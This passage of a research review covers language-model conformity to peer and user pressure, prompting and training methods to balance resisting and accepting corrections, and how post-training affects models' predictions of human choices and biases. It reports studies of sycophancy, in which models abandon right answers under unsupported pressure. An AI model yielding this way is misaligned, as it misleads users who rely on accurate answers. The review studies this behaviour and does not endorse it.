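Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of changing the prompt to reduce conformity. Four came from earlier researchers, including two from BenchForm, and they devised the other two, Anchored Reconsideration and Reasoning-first. On MMLU, the methods changed the two scores by the following number of percentage points:

| Method | What it adds to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
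|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
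| Reasoning-first | Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, they and the unmodified prompt lie close to one downward line on each question set, which accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in their resistance. Reasoning-first also lies close to the line on GPQA and SimpleQA, but is about 3 points above it on MMLU. Reflection, which gains the most resistance on MMLU, loses nearly two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gains.

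A made-up example shows how this trade-off arises. Suppose a model is confident in 80 of its 100 right answers and 40 of its 100 wrong ones, and yields to peers whenever it is unsure. Its resistance is 80% and its receptivity 60%. If an instruction makes it keep half of the answers it is unsure of, it keeps 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so resistance rises to 90% and receptivity falls to 30%. The instruction can't protect only the right answers, because the peers' messages look the same whether the peers are right or wrong.

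Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that any filter that blocked only harmful changes of answer would have to detect when the model's original answer was right, because giving up an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right. Hu tested how well models' confidence and internal activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Six families of models scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Steering activations towards or away from the model's internal signal of correctness changed how often it revised its answers, but harmful and helpful revisions rose and fell together.

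The limit applies to filtering after the fact, and better evidence beforehand can still help. In Hu's tests, a unanimously wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, so a developer can reduce the harm by choosing peers less likely to share the same mistake.

### When reasoning improves both

Deriving the answer gives the model evidence that does not come from the peers. In the first example, the model's first answer had a 39% chance of being right after four peers who had copied one another disagreed with it. Suppose the model then works out the answer by a separate method that is right 90% of the time. That chance rises to 85% if the result supports its first answer and falls to 7% if it supports the peers. A good derivation helps the model keep right answers and abandon wrong ones, but a method that is right half the time would leave the chance at 39%.

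Hussain and Nielbo found this pattern when they divided the 57 MMLU subjects by whether a model could work out the answers. In 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the other 37, where answers mostly depend on recall, neither score changed much. SimpleQA also tests recall. GPQA answers can often be worked out, but these models rarely did so correctly, and reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0.

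They divided the subjects after noticing the difference between question sets, so the division is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. But a rater who knew only the rule for dividing the subjects agreed on 56 of the 57. A larger problem is that the experiment had no condition in which models reasoned without peers. A model that reasons its way from a wrong answer to the right one counts as receptive even if the peers didn't influence it. Some of the gain in receptivity may therefore come from better problem-solving.

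Reasoning does not reliably help elsewhere either. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews this research and reports that reasoning can make models less likely to conform to a wrong consensus but also less willing to accept a correct one.

### Training against conformity

Prompts only change how a model uses what it has already learned, and Hussain and Nielbo tested only one wording of each. Training might do better, but it can have the same drawback. Consistency training, for example, reduced the influence of right suggestions as well as wrong ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two models discuss trivia questions, branching each conversation into several possible replies. They scored each reply by how many right answers it led to, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They trained one version only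 on examples of holding firm, and another on a balance of holding firm and giving way.

| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both scores in both models. The trained 8B model's decisions to switch depended mostly on the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, so it seems to have learned to use information it already had. Training can therefore improve both scores where simple instructions improve one at the expense of the other, at least up to the limit of the model's self-knowledge. But these models faced a single partner who argued for an answer, not a unanimous group. Some of the models trained only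 to resist also learned to refuse questions, which probably lowered their scores.

Training a model to resist users' objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep right answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes when shown real evidence fell by about 50. On questions about obscure subjects, however, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased corrections by about 10. Training models both to resist unsupported objections and to accept evidence failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

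Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, trained models on questions that came with peers' answers. Supervised training on the right answers lowered resistance to peer pressure by about 16 points and raised the share of mistakes that models corrected by 6.6 points. Reinforcement learning brought resistance back to within a point of its original level and kept the gain in corrections. It also encouraged the models to reason before answering, so the benefit may come partly from that.

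### Accepting corrections is not predicting people

These experiments scored the trained models against the right answer, and the results don't show how well the models forecast people. A model with perfect resistance and receptivity would never have followed Asch's wrong majority, so it could not use its own answers to predict those of his subjects. A forecasting prompt that reports what most people chose could also sway the model's own judgment, since models have favored an invented currency when told that people liked it.

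More conformist models don't necessarily predict people better. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that when models revise their answers in group discussions, they follow their peers more closely than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports a similar error at the group level. If a model predicts people by giving its own answer, making it somewhat less conformist could improve its forecasts, but removing all conformity would make it miss the people who do yield to the majority.

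Models may also respond to different features of a group than people do. In Asch's experiments, a single truthful partner prevented most of the subjects' errors. When Hussain and Nielbo replaced one of four wrong peers with a correct one, the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer on MMLU fell only from 22.8% to 15.3%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a model that predicted people's behavior from its own might underestimate how much one ally helps them resist a majority.

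## Predicting real human choices before and after post-training

Debiasing by training is one kind of post-training, so the effect of ordinary post-training on how well models predict people gives a rough idea of what to expect. Researchers have measured this effect by comparing how well base models and their post-trained versions predict the recorded choices of real people. The three largest comparisons had different results. Base models predicted people better in one, large assistants did in another, and the third found that it depends on the task.

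### Transcripts of psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every answer. The researchers ran base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on these transcripts and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer the person chose.

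In one transcript, the participant had to press E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. The participant mistakenly pressed R for "seaplane". A model based only on English vocabulary would predict E, but a good predictor of people would also assign some probability to R.

The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual answer), averaged over all answers

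Lower is better. Suppose someone sees ten real words, presses E for eight of them and R for two. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Probability the model gives to E | Average NLL |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

The last model can produce the right answers but still scores worse than a coin flip, because each of its two mistakes adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to its log loss.

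Post-training made the predictions worse. Binz and colleagues measure the decline with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

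The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't by itself mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did. The trend also comes from a single model family.

Every type of experiment showed some loss, with the largest in reasoning and psycholinguistic tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. If so, debiasing might well do the same. But this can't explain the losses in psycholinguistics, where people judge things like whether a word exists or how similar two words are. For those losses, they suggest that post-training moves a model away from its original purpose of modelling human language, which would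 be an effect of post-training in general, not of removing biases.

Post-training changed which answers the models rated most likely, as well as how much probability they gave them. A higher average NLL doesn't show this by itself, because NLL can also rise when a model's answers only become less random. Suppose people choose an option 60% of the time, and post-training moves a model's probability for it from 60% to 95%. The average NLL rises from 0.67 to 1.23, but the model's most likely answer is the same, so it matches people's choices just as often. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options, and found that the post-trained models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often.

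Telling the models about the participant did not improve their predictions. The researchers started the transcript with an interview that gave details such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses. The effect on predictions ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02, and the details helped no more in developmental experiments, where age makes a known difference. The person's earlier answers, already in the transcript, may have contained most of the useful information.

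The method may disadvantage post-trained models. They were trained for chats but had to continue a plain transcript, and the reasoning models could not reason before each answer. Binz and colleagues tried the models' own chat formats, but these made the predictions worse, especially for Qwen3.

Psych-201 also contains little data on the biases that debiasing usually targets. The studies added since an earlier version include work on loss aversion and the moral dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used to study omission bias. Many others are about learning from rewards, and none is listed as a test of framing or anchoring.

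### Games with a history and gambles without one

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products over 20 rounds, and the buyer decides each time whether to believe the recommendation. People also negotiated prices and played two classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times in a row. They played against language models without knowing this for certain.

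For each decision, the researchers gave a model the game so far and compared its probabilities for words such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what people did and recorded which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out comparisons in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3 or either model put more than a fifth of its probability on irrelevant words.

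| Task | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In multi-round games, base models beat their post-trained counterparts at predicting human choices in almost ten comparisons for every one they lost. Without any exclusions, they still won 380 comparisons to 100. These counts make the result look more certain than it is, because the model pairs are not independent. Qwen models make up 32 of the 120 pairs, and some pairs share a model. But base models did better in all four kinds of game.

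Some of the losses were large. In bargaining, the correlation between Llama 3 70B's probabilities and people's decisions fell from 0.35 in the base version to −0.36 in the post-trained version. The post-trained version tended to assign higher probabilities of acceptance to the offers people refused, which overconfidence alone can't explain.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Base models normally received plain text and post-trained models a chat, but base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received a chat. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten wordings of the prompt in bargaining and negotiation, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Even when one of these wordings asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 to 3.

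The result reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games, which people played only once, and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. They also led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Post-trained models had small first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion too, though these could be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely people follow normative theory. In a one-shot game, the theory's answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and bluff, and post-training steers models away from such behaviour. However,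 the result for one-shot games needs checking, because the paper's appendix lists correlations near zero between every model and people's choices, and the researchers' own rule should have excluded such pairs.

Post-training usually improved predictions of people's lottery choices. This result matters more for debiasing because the lottery task is the closest to a classic bias test like the disease problem. In both, people choose once between options with stated chances, and there is no opponent. One lottery problem offers a choice between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Between 28 and 31 people answered each of 1,001 such problems, and the models had to predict the share who chose each lottery.

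The improvement should be interpreted cautiously, partly because it depends on the model family. Of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model did better in 12, and Qwen2-72B's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with post-training. In most other families, the post-trained model did better. Yi-34B rose from 0.48 to 0.82, and Yi-1.5-34B from 0.13 to 0.74. But a base model with a correlation of 0.13 is barely doing the task, so post-training may have taught some models to compare the lotteries without teaching them anything about people.

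A model can also predict lottery choices fairly well without accounting for any bias. If most people usually prefer the lottery that pays more on average, a model can calculate expected values and its predictions will correlate highly with people's choices, even if it misses every case where they choose the lottery that pays less on average.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training can't simply have erased what the models had learned, because they would then have done worse on everything. They conclude that the knowledge survives and that post-training changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses. That is plausible, but the mixed results don't prove it. Post-training could erase what a model had learned about how people retaliate in long games and also make it better at interpreting descriptions of lotteries.

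### Predicting the shares of a population

SimBench, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests whether a model can predict what share of a group chooses each answer to a question. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries.

The score starts from the total variation distance between the real shares and the predicted ones:

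distance = ½ × Σ |real share − predicted share|, summed over the options

It then compares the model with an even guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ even guess's distance)

A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than an even guess is negative. Two examples show how much depends on the question:

| People's answers | Model's prediction | Model's distance | Even guess's distance | Score |
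|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 95% / 5% | 0.35 | 0.10 | −250 |
| 95% / 5% | 99% / 1% | 0.04 | 0.45 | 91 |

The model picks the more popular option and is overconfident both times, but its overconfidence lowers its score severely only where people disagree. Hu and colleagues publish less extreme scores because they divide by the even guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.30, the two predictions would score −17 and 87.

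The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Instruction tuning hurt most of the small models and helped the large ones:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
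| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |

The effect of tuning also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly among the options. They grouped the questions by entropy and averaged the gain from instruction tuning across 13 pairs of models. The gain was as high as 40 points where people agreed, fell to zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss above that. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.942.

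With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. The students' answers to the disease problem have entropies of 0.86 and 0.76 in the two frames, so that problem is near the point where tuning stops helping.

The correlation of −0.942 describes averages over groups of questions, and results for single questions vary far more. In a related analysis, human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only about 17% of the variation in distance.

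Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. A model that always predicted an even split would be off by 0.10 on a 60/40 question and by 0.45 on a 95/5 question. Base models spread their probability more widely than tuned ones, so they would look better on divided questions even if their predictions contained no information about how people divide. Mode-seeking training, which Hu and colleagues blame for the loss, may still contribute to it, but their data don't separate it from this effect.

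Hu and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of tuning's effect passed through the entropy of the model's predictions. Tuning lowered this entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score about 15.6 points higher, so narrower predictions lowered the score by roughly 1.74 points (0.11 × 15.6, calculated before rounding). Apart from this, tuning added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. They attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following, but the two kinds of model also received different questions.

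### Stated percentages and token probabilities

Large instruction-tuned models beat their base versions in SimBench but not in Psych-201, and in the bargaining game the base models' lead even grew with size. The median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The three studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

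| | Binz and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One person's next answer | One person's next decision, or a group's choice rate for one-shot games and lotteries | A group's shares |
| Elicitation, base models | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Elicitation, post-trained models | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Stated percentages |
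| Score | NLL | Correlation | Total variation distance |

The difference in elicitation is probably the most important. SimBench had base models answer as the group and used their next-token probabilities as the prediction, but it asked instruction-tuned models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. When Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for tuned models as well, every model they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. With that method, SimBench might have favoured base models too.

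An assistant's token probabilities mostly reflect how it would answer, while its stated percentages forecast how other people would. A model that is unbiased but predicts people correctly (the bottom row of the redwood table) would fail on token probabilities and do well on stated percentages. Some of the loss in Psych-201 may therefore reflect a change in the models' own answers, which is the goal of debiasing, rather than a loss of knowledge about people.

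Nobody has yet asked the post-trained models for stated percentages on Psych-201, so the size of this effect is unknown. But elicitation can't explain all the results, because post-trained models predicted lottery choices better than base models when measured by token probabilities, and predicted choices in multi-round games worse even when the prompt asked for a prediction.

For the same reason, the mediation analysis can't isolate the benefit of instruction-following. The 6.46 points come from comparing tuned models that forecast percentages with base models that simply answered, so they include any advantage of asking for a forecast.

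### Scores, history and the type of task

The choice of score also matters. Suppose that 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the first option in three problems, and a model predicts 95%, 50% and 5%. The correlation is perfect, because the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real shares. But the model is off by 35 points on two of the problems, and its average NLL on the first is 1.23, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. Correlation ignores this overconfidence, while NLL and total variation distance penalise it. A post-trained model could therefore win by correlation and lose by NLL on the same lotteries.

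Predicting a person also differs from predicting a group. Psych-201 transcripts and multi-round games, unlike SimBench questions, include a record of what the person has done so far. Base models are trained to continue documents, so they may be good at predicting from patterns in that record, such as a participant who keeps pressing R or a player who rejects every offer below half. The change between the first and second rounds of bargaining fits this explanation. If it is right, much of the damage from post-training is to the ability to continue a record of someone's behaviour, and a model could lose some of that ability and still predict how people in general respond to a frame.

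Details about people didn't help in either setting. In SimBench, the five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when predicting a specific demographic group than when predicting the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which groups differ most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

Accuracy also varied by type of task within SimBench. The best models predicted opinion surveys well but did worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, they often did worse than if they had guessed that people split evenly among the answers. Developers train assistants not to express such attitudes, and this training seems to affect what the assistants expect of other people, even when they are asked for percentages. This is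 the closest parallel in these studies to the worry about debiasing, although people know that they believe a conspiracy theory and don't notice when an anchor sways them.

A framing or anchoring experiment asks a single question, gives the model no history and compares groups of people. In those respects it is more like lotteries and SimBench than a long game, and that similarity favours large post-trained models. But the three studies report how close the predictions were on average, and none reports the framing effect or anchoring index a model would predict. A model could do well on average and still underestimate how far people's answers move when the wording changes.

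None of the studies isolates the effect of removing a bias, either. Post-training changes a model's format, tone, confidence, willingness to discuss unpleasant attitudes and skill at following instructions all at once. The researchers did not measure how susceptible the same models were to bias on the same questions, so they can't say whether the models that lost the most bias also lost the most accuracy about people. A fair test would compare forecasts from a debiased copy of a model with forecasts from a copy given the same amount of unrelated training, using the same prompts for both.

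### Newer models

These comparisons leave out the leading models of 2026 because their developers don't release the base versions. Researchers can still test how well the finished models predict people, and larger or newer models don't always do better. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), which covers both attitudes and behaviour, GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Newer models were only slightly better than older ones. The GPT-4.1 result conflicts with SimBench, where larger models generally did better, but all the scores in the security and privacy study were within about 13 points of each other.

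*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tests models on 24 established cognitive tasks, some of which measure both how well a model acts and how well it predicts people. One is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes from time to time. Of seven open models, Nox sorted the cards correctly most often, but it predicted people's choices worse than an even guess would, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.55 compared with 1.39 (lower is better). Minitaur, which was trained on human data, predicted them best. However, when every model took its most probable option, Minitaur also sorted best, so the contrast between sorting well and predicting people well depends partly on how one turns probabilities into actions.

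Nox was the best open model at both acting and predicting on another task, in which people choose repeatedly between two uncertain options, with few or many choices still to come. A recent Claude Haiku model predicted people's choices on this task with an NLL of 0.390, slightly better than the 0.400 of a cognitive model fitted to human data, so an assistant can evidently predict people well on some tasks. But on two tasks about interpreting language, the Haiku model's NLL was infinite because it gave zero probability to answers that people chose. A single such answer makes the average infinite, so the score shows that the model was extremely overconfident but not how well it made its other predictions.

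Newer models still depart from normative standards in some of their own choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) offered 12 post-trained models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium product. Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure, such as a treat, than when it suggested a practical purchase. On average, models chose it more than twice as often. People shift in the same direction. Neither larger size nor longer reasoning reliably reduced the models' shift.

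But the resemblance was partly superficial. Sun and colleagues used a theory of human choice in which thinking of a purchase as a treat should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Both changes appeared together in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A forecaster who relied on such a model's own choices might predict the direction of the human shift but misjudge how it depends on price. However, the researchers compared the models only with the theory and did not ask people the same questions.

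Whether further training makes a model worse at predicting people also depends on what developers train it on. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on people's preferences between answers does not by itself make a model respond more like a person, and can make it respond less like one. Training on answers people wrote on Reddit and StackExchange removed much of the difference between the model's responses and people's. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a Llama model, on psychology experiments, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen.

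## Asking assistant models to play or predict biased people

Training on human data takes a lot of data and changes the model. It would be simpler to leave a rational assistant as it is and ask it for the human error when someone needs it. Researchers have tried three kinds of request, shown here for the disease problem:

- **Act as a participant:** "You are taking part in a study. Which programme do you choose?"
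- **Predict people:** "What percentage of people would choose each programme?"
- **Act as a participant, with the bias named:** "You are taking part in a study and are easily swayed by framing. Which programme do you choose?"

An adviser needs to predict what biased people will do. Asking an assistant model to play a biased person may only produce the model's own answer, worded as a person might say it. Naming the bias in the prompt gives away part of the answer, because the model no longer has to work out whether a bias applies, only how strong it is.

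### Expecting people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2025, first posted in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues used 9,831 questions that offered a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each question. They asked models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of people choosing each gamble, or to choose as a participant.

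When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a participant's choice, it predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o played a participant instead, the correlation was 0.90.

Part of the gap comes from asking for a single choice, because always guessing the more popular one makes people look more consistent than they are. Asking for the share of people who would make each choice avoids this problem, but it lowered the correlation with expected value only slightly.

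Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much closer to people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with those choices at 0.60, and further analysis suggested that the model sometimes ignored the probabilities. Reasoning raised the correlation to 0.64 but increased the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160 because it led the model to make all-or-nothing predictions.

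GPT-4o could predict less rational behaviour, though. When Liu and colleagues asked it what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

People also overestimate each other's rationality. In another test, people and models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking it instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both rankings closely matched a theory that assumes people choose rationally. Liu and colleagues suggest that human feedback may teach models what people expect of others instead of what people do. They did not ask people to predict the gambles, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o predicted them worse than a person would.

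Some later models make the same mistake. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes an experiment in which five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overestimated how strategically sophisticated people are. In the game they played, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others have worked that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0.

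### Naming the bias

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested role-play on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the current option. They had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make a choice, such as how to divide a budget between car safety and highway safety. The share of people who chose a 60/40 split rose from 14% when a different split was current policy to about half when 60/40 was. A larger study by the same researchers, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, added 548 people who answered framing problems.

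Before the choice, some people answered simple yes-or-no questions. Others had to compare musicians described in terms of one another and remember the details, which they found more mentally demanding. The models received the same conversations, along with the participant's age, sex and other details. One instruction said only that the model was a participant, and another told it to be highly susceptible to biases such as framing and status quo bias. (A third, to answer naturally as a human, gave results similar to the first.)

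The table shows the size of each bias as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

As with Cohen's d, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The maximum, about 3.14, occurs when everyone in one group chooses an option and nobody in the other does. The first number in each cell was measured after the simple conversation, and the second after the demanding one.

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1 as participant | GPT-4.1, biases named |
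|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: version of the disease problem | 0.21 / 0.73 | 1.77 / 2.45 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Framing: travel choice, with or without an environmental message | 0.23 / 0.57 | 2.22 / 1.98 | 0.35 / 0.74 |
| Framing: distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 1.17 / 0.93 |
| Status quo: safety budget | 0.78 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 | 2.78 / 2.78 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 2.77 / 2.76 |
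| Status quo: college job | 0.46 / 0.58 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.19 / 2.63 |

When asked to play an ordinary participant, GPT-4.1 showed every bias that people showed, but usually much more strongly than they did. Naming the biases brought the first two framing effects much closer to the size seen in people. But it also produced a large effect in the restaurant problem, where people showed no significant effect, and raised the budget effect close to the maximum.

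Pairing each of the six problems with each of the two conversations gives 12 cases, and people showed a significant bias in six of them. When asked to answer as an ordinary participant, GPT-4.1 matched people in 75% of cases, meaning that both showed a bias or neither did. It matched them in 58% when the prompt named the biases. A model that showed a bias in every case would have matched them in 50%.

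Naming the biases in the prompt seemed to help GPT-4.1 reproduce the effect of mental load. In people, the first two framing effects grew after the demanding conversation, while the status quo effects barely changed. When GPT-4.1 was asked to act as an ordinary participant, it became less biased in the travel and budget problems after the conversation. When the prompt named the biases, its travel effect grew and its budget effect stayed the same, as in people. Across the six problems, the rank correlation between the changes in people and in GPT-4.1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77. Six problems are too few to show that the improvement is real.

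Other models did worse. GPT-5's changes correlated negatively with people's, at −0.77 as an ordinary participant and −0.31 when the prompt named the biases. Naming the biases also raised how often it matched people on whether there was a bias, from 33% to 67%. For Llama 4, naming them lowered the correlation from −0.03 to −0.71.

The human results also need checking. The larger study's confidence intervals are about half as wide as the companion paper's for the same status quo effects. The wider intervals look right for about 46 people in each framing group, and with them the increase in the disease effect from 0.21 to 0.73 would fall just short of statistical significance.

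The investment problem is doubtful for another reason. Pilli and Nallur report that people showed no status quo bias on it, but in their table of choices, 74% of people chose the moderate-risk investment when they already held it, compared with 22% when they held the high-risk one. That would be a large bias, so either the table or the effect size must be wrong. The restaurant problem is therefore better evidence that naming a bias can make a model show it where people don't.

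Replacing the participants' replies with random text barely changed how accurately the models predicted individuals. The models apparently responded to the problem and the chatbot's questions rather than to the person. This is consistent with Psych-201, where personal details did not help.

### Testing one published finding at a time

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments, including the disease problem and Jacowitz and Kahneman's work on anchoring, as a benchmark called HumanStudy-Bench. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, played the participants. The researchers then repeated the original statistical tests on the models' answers to check 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported.

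One of their scores measures whether people and models support the same conclusion:

agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h₊, h₋ and h₀ are the probabilities, given the human data, that an effect is positive, negative or absent, and a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the same probabilities given the simulated data. Suppose a positive effect is 95% likely and no effect 5% likely given the human data, but 10% and 90% likely given the simulated data. The agreement is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. In practice, many scores were near 0 or 1, with a quarter above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1.

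In half the cases where the human experiment had found an effect in one direction, the simulation found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Of the simulated effects that went in the right direction and that the researchers could compare, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. On the disease problem, models often chose the certain programme under both frames. In another experiment, students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. The gap between the students' ratings of themselves and of their peers was 1.71 points, but the median simulated gap was 0.63.

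Published effect sizes are an imperfect standard. The original framing effect had an h of 1.05, but the paper cites later estimates as low as 0.31 on a similar scale. A simulated effect half the published size could therefore be closer to the true size. But inflated published sizes can't explain why the models overestimated effects more often than they underestimated them.

Telling a model to act as a human participant raised agreement noticeably on 15 hypotheses and lowered it on another 15. Adding demographic details raised average agreement by 0.034, and adding a life story made almost no further difference on average. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

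### The right direction with the wrong spread

A simulation can get the direction of an effect right and still misrepresent the people who produce it. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) ran nine experiments on 11 models, covering business decisions such as ordering stock, bidding and forecasting demand. None was a reasoning model, and the oldest was GPT-3.5. The researchers asked the models to maximise profit, not to imitate people, so any biases were the models' own.

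The models reproduced many of the published effects, and the largest Qwen model succeeded on seven of the nine experiments. For example, people tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nine of the 11 models did both.

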